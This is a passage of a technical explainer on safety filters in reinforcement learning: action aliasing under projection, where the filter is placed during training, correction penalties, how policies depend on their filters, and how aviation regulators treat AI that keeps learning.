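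The filter that checked for a safe stop allowed no violations in any of the five training runs on each task. The filter that used a learned score allowed some, but fewer than either of two comparison methods without a filter. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of the comparison methods. In the circling task, the policy trained with the stopping check had the highest return.

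The theorem can't explain that higher score, since an unfiltered learner could in principle find the same behaviour. The filter probably helped by keeping the learner from wasting time on crashes. Neither filter was perfect, so the experiments show that a good approximation did not noticeably reduce performance in two tasks. A filter with a much smaller safe set could still reduce it a lot.

### Many proposals, one action

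Training may not find the best safe behaviour, even if it is available. The main obstacle is that a projection maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing.

In the earlier braking example, with a limit of −2 m/s², proposals of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 all resulted in an executed action of −2. If the reward for an executed action u is −(u + 3)², the best action is −3. All three proposals earn −1, so the gradient at a proposal of 1 is zero and gradient ascent never changes it. Starting from −2.5, which is already safe, gradient ascent would move the proposal to −3.

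Random exploration can help. If the policy adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to its proposal of 1, about 7% of its proposals fall below −2, and most of these earn a higher reward. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one proposal in a billion falls below −2.

When an action has several dimensions, the projection usually blocks only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary. But at a corner where two constraints meet, it maps a wedge of proposed actions to a single point, which blocks the whole gradient for those proposals.

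Aliasing doesn't threaten safety, since the car brakes at 2 m/s² as the filter requires. It also does no harm if the projection already gives the best permitted action.

### Part of the environment or part of the policy

A designer can include a fixed filter in training in two ways. The first is to treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm uses only the policy's proposed actions and the rewards that follow, and the second is to treat it as the policy's last layer and pass gradients through it, as with the optimization layers described earlier.

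Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions have the same optimal return. For some algorithms, the two versions are identical at every update. A2C, for example, samples actions from its policy and uses a critic that rates states instead of actions, so the critic is unaffected by whether an action counts as proposed or applied.

The versions differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3, whose critic rates each action. With the filter in the environment, the critic learns the value of raw proposals. A perfect critic would give the same value to all proposals that lead to the same action, but a real critic's errors can leave a slope between them that moves the policy. With the filter in the policy, the derivative of the projection is exactly zero in the blocked direction, regardless of the critic's accuracy.

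The experiments fit this explanation. Markgraf and colleagues trained policies with TD3 on four simulated tasks, with seven runs each. Treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better than treating it as part of the policy for balancing a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. On the simplest task, a pendulum, the two approaches performed about equally.

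The usual remedy is to penalize the policy for being corrected, by

w·‖u_prop − u‖²,

where u is the action that the filter applies. With w = 0.5 and a proposal of 1 in the braking example, the penalty is 4.5 and falls as the proposal moves towards −2. A designer can subtract it from the reward or add it to the policy's loss.

The penalty in the loss moves a proposal only as far as the boundary of the safe set. With a step size of 0.5, each update halves the distance, so the proposal goes from 1 to −0.5, then −1.25, and never passes the boundary at −2. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train an additional critic that estimates all future penalties. An action well inside the safe set may prevent later corrections, so this critic can move the policy past the boundary.

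The additional critic worked better on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, where safe behaviour and good performance mostly coincide, while the simple loss worked better for steering around obstacles, where the best route passes close to them. With one of these two remedies, training through the filter did at least as well as treating the filter as part of the environment and adding a penalty to the reward, but it took 3 to 12 times as long. For most designers, it seems sensible to start with the environment version and a penalty.

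### Gradients through the simulator

Some newer algorithms compute the reward gradient by differentiating through the simulated physics. They often need fewer simulated steps, but they have no critic error to smooth the flat region. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) proves that the projection's derivative loses rank for unsafe proposals wherever it is defined, so the whole gradient vanishes when the action is a single number.

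One study compared projection with a ray mask, a relative of the gauge map that pulls every proposal, even a safe one, towards the centre of the safe set. No two proposals along a ray lead to the same action under the mask, so some gradient always remains. The table gives the results of ten runs of each method with one learning algorithm. Higher returns are better, and the averages exclude runs that got stuck.

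| Safeguard in training | Pendulum: stuck runs | Quadrotor: return | Energy system: return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −157 | −114,164 |
| Projection | 2 | −333 | −89,167 |
| Ray mask | 0 | −251 | −8,793 |

The number of stuck runs differs too little to prove anything, but performance on the quadrotor clearly dropped. Adding the squared-distance penalty to the projection restored it to about the level of training without a safeguard. Walter and colleagues suggest that weaker gradients made learning more stable on the energy system, which is noisy.

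Another approach tested was to pass the gradient through the ray mask as if the mask had changed nothing. This is quick, and the gradient points in the right direction if the best action is safe. If the best action is unsafe, training can settle on the wrong point on the boundary of the safe set. Five of the thirty runs got stuck, at least one on each of the three tasks. On the pendulum, projection made training about five times slower, and the ray mask made it almost ten times slower.

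### Taking the filter away

The guarantee applies to the policy and filter together. In the braking example, a policy that proposes 1 m/s² gets the same result as one that proposes −2 m/s², so training does not favour either. Without the filter, the first policy accelerates towards the car in front.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence with a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a figure-eight extending slightly beyond its permitted area. They tested each policy with and without the filter. The maximum return was 250.

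| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy that performed best with the filter was almost useless without it. A heavier penalty for corrections removed this dependence and lowered performance by only a few points. Even so, every policy in the table violated the constraints without the filter, partly because the task rewards the drone for following a path that leaves the permitted area.

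A penalty weight of 100 lowered the return, although in theory the penalty need not do so, because a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs it.

The filter reduced violations during training from 82.8% of steps to about 0.2%. Some remained because the filter could relax its state constraints with slack variables. On the real drone, the policy trained with the filter and a correction penalty of 1 scored 316 out of 375. Policies trained without the filter scored 264 with no penalty and 312 with a penalty for violations, so most of the gain came from taking the constraints into account during training, whether through the filter or a penalty.

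### Policies that work with the filter

A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing actions that the filter has to replace. The cruise-control comparison showed how harmful this can be. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a game between two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

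One method first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then freezes the filter and trains policies with the filter in place, without penalizing them when it corrects their actions. These policies won 76.5% of their games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Adding the same filter after training to policies from four other methods raised their safety rates by up to 22 percentage points, in one case to 91.5%, but none of them won more than 54% of its games.

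In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. The policies had learned tactics that the filter interrupted.

Wu and colleagues extend the optimality theorem to such games. With perfect filters, if neither robot can improve on its strategy in the filtered game, neither can in the original game, as long as both sides act safely. Their learned filter was not perfect, since one game in ten still included a violation. Against a human opponent, the real robot completed its task in 14 of 20 trials and violated a safety rule in three.

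### Making the policy itself safer

Other researchers use the filter only as a teacher. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, train a network to imitate an expert driver and then run it without a filter. Each training round has two stages:

1. One gradient step moves the network's actions towards the expert's.
2. Several further steps move them towards the nearest actions that the filter would accept. The number of these steps grows slowly during training.

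An alternative is to add a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss, but this leaves a bias toward the expert's unsafe actions. Suppose the expert's action is 1 and actions above −2 are forbidden. With a penalty weight of 10, minimizing (u − 1)² + 10·(u + 2)² gives u = −1.73, which is still forbidden. With separate imitation and safety steps, the imitation step might move the action from −2 to −1.7. If each safety step halves the remaining violation, five of them bring the action back to −1.99, and more steps bring it closer to −2.

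Cao and Borrelli prove that under certain conditions the violations shrink to zero in the training states. The proof doesn't cover any other state. One condition is that the safety steps move the actions fairly directly towards the safe set, and this condition failed in their racing experiment. The filter flagged only about 7% of the states, and because the policy uses the same weights for all states, most of the change from each block of safety steps affected actions that were already safe.

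The method still reduced violations in simulation. Plain imitation broke the track limits in 15.3% of episodes, while the interleaved version did so in 1.0%, with the same lap time. The best penalty weight gave 5.8%. Safe examples alone did not produce a safe policy, since imitating an expert whose actions had already passed through the filter gave 6.7%.

The improvement came mainly from the data. During training, the network drove the car and the expert labelled the states it reached, so a safer network collected better examples. A new network trained by plain imitation broke the limits in 3.6% of episodes when its examples came from an interleaved run, compared with 30.6% when they came from a plain run.

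All seven violations in the 720 test episodes came from two of the six training runs, so another run's violation rate could exceed 1%. Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a filter as a fallback.

### What aviation regulators say about continued learning

Regulators face the same choice between freezing a system and letting it learn. In a presentation on its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024) distinguishes "learned AI", which is fixed once training ends, from "learning AI", which can keep learning during operation. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the roadmap warns that systems that keep learning may end up "weakening their original safety profile".

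The roadmap does not rule out such systems. According to Unmanned Airspace, it requires their developers to build safety assurance into the operating environment or the learning process. If a system learns only between flights, its developer must assure each new version, which limits how often they can update it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. It published a proposal on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA. In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes the framework as "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. Aviación al Día reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to the separate branches of aviation.

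A frozen filter suits both approaches if the policy learns only between flights, because the developer can reuse the filter's proof for every new version. But the proof covers only the filter's constraints. A new policy that never flies too close to another aircraft might still run low on fuel, so each version would need other checks.

Learning in flight is harder to justify. A developer could argue that a frozen filter provides the assurance the FAA wants in the operating environment. Under EASA's proposal, the developer would first have to show that the policy behind the filter is not safety-related.
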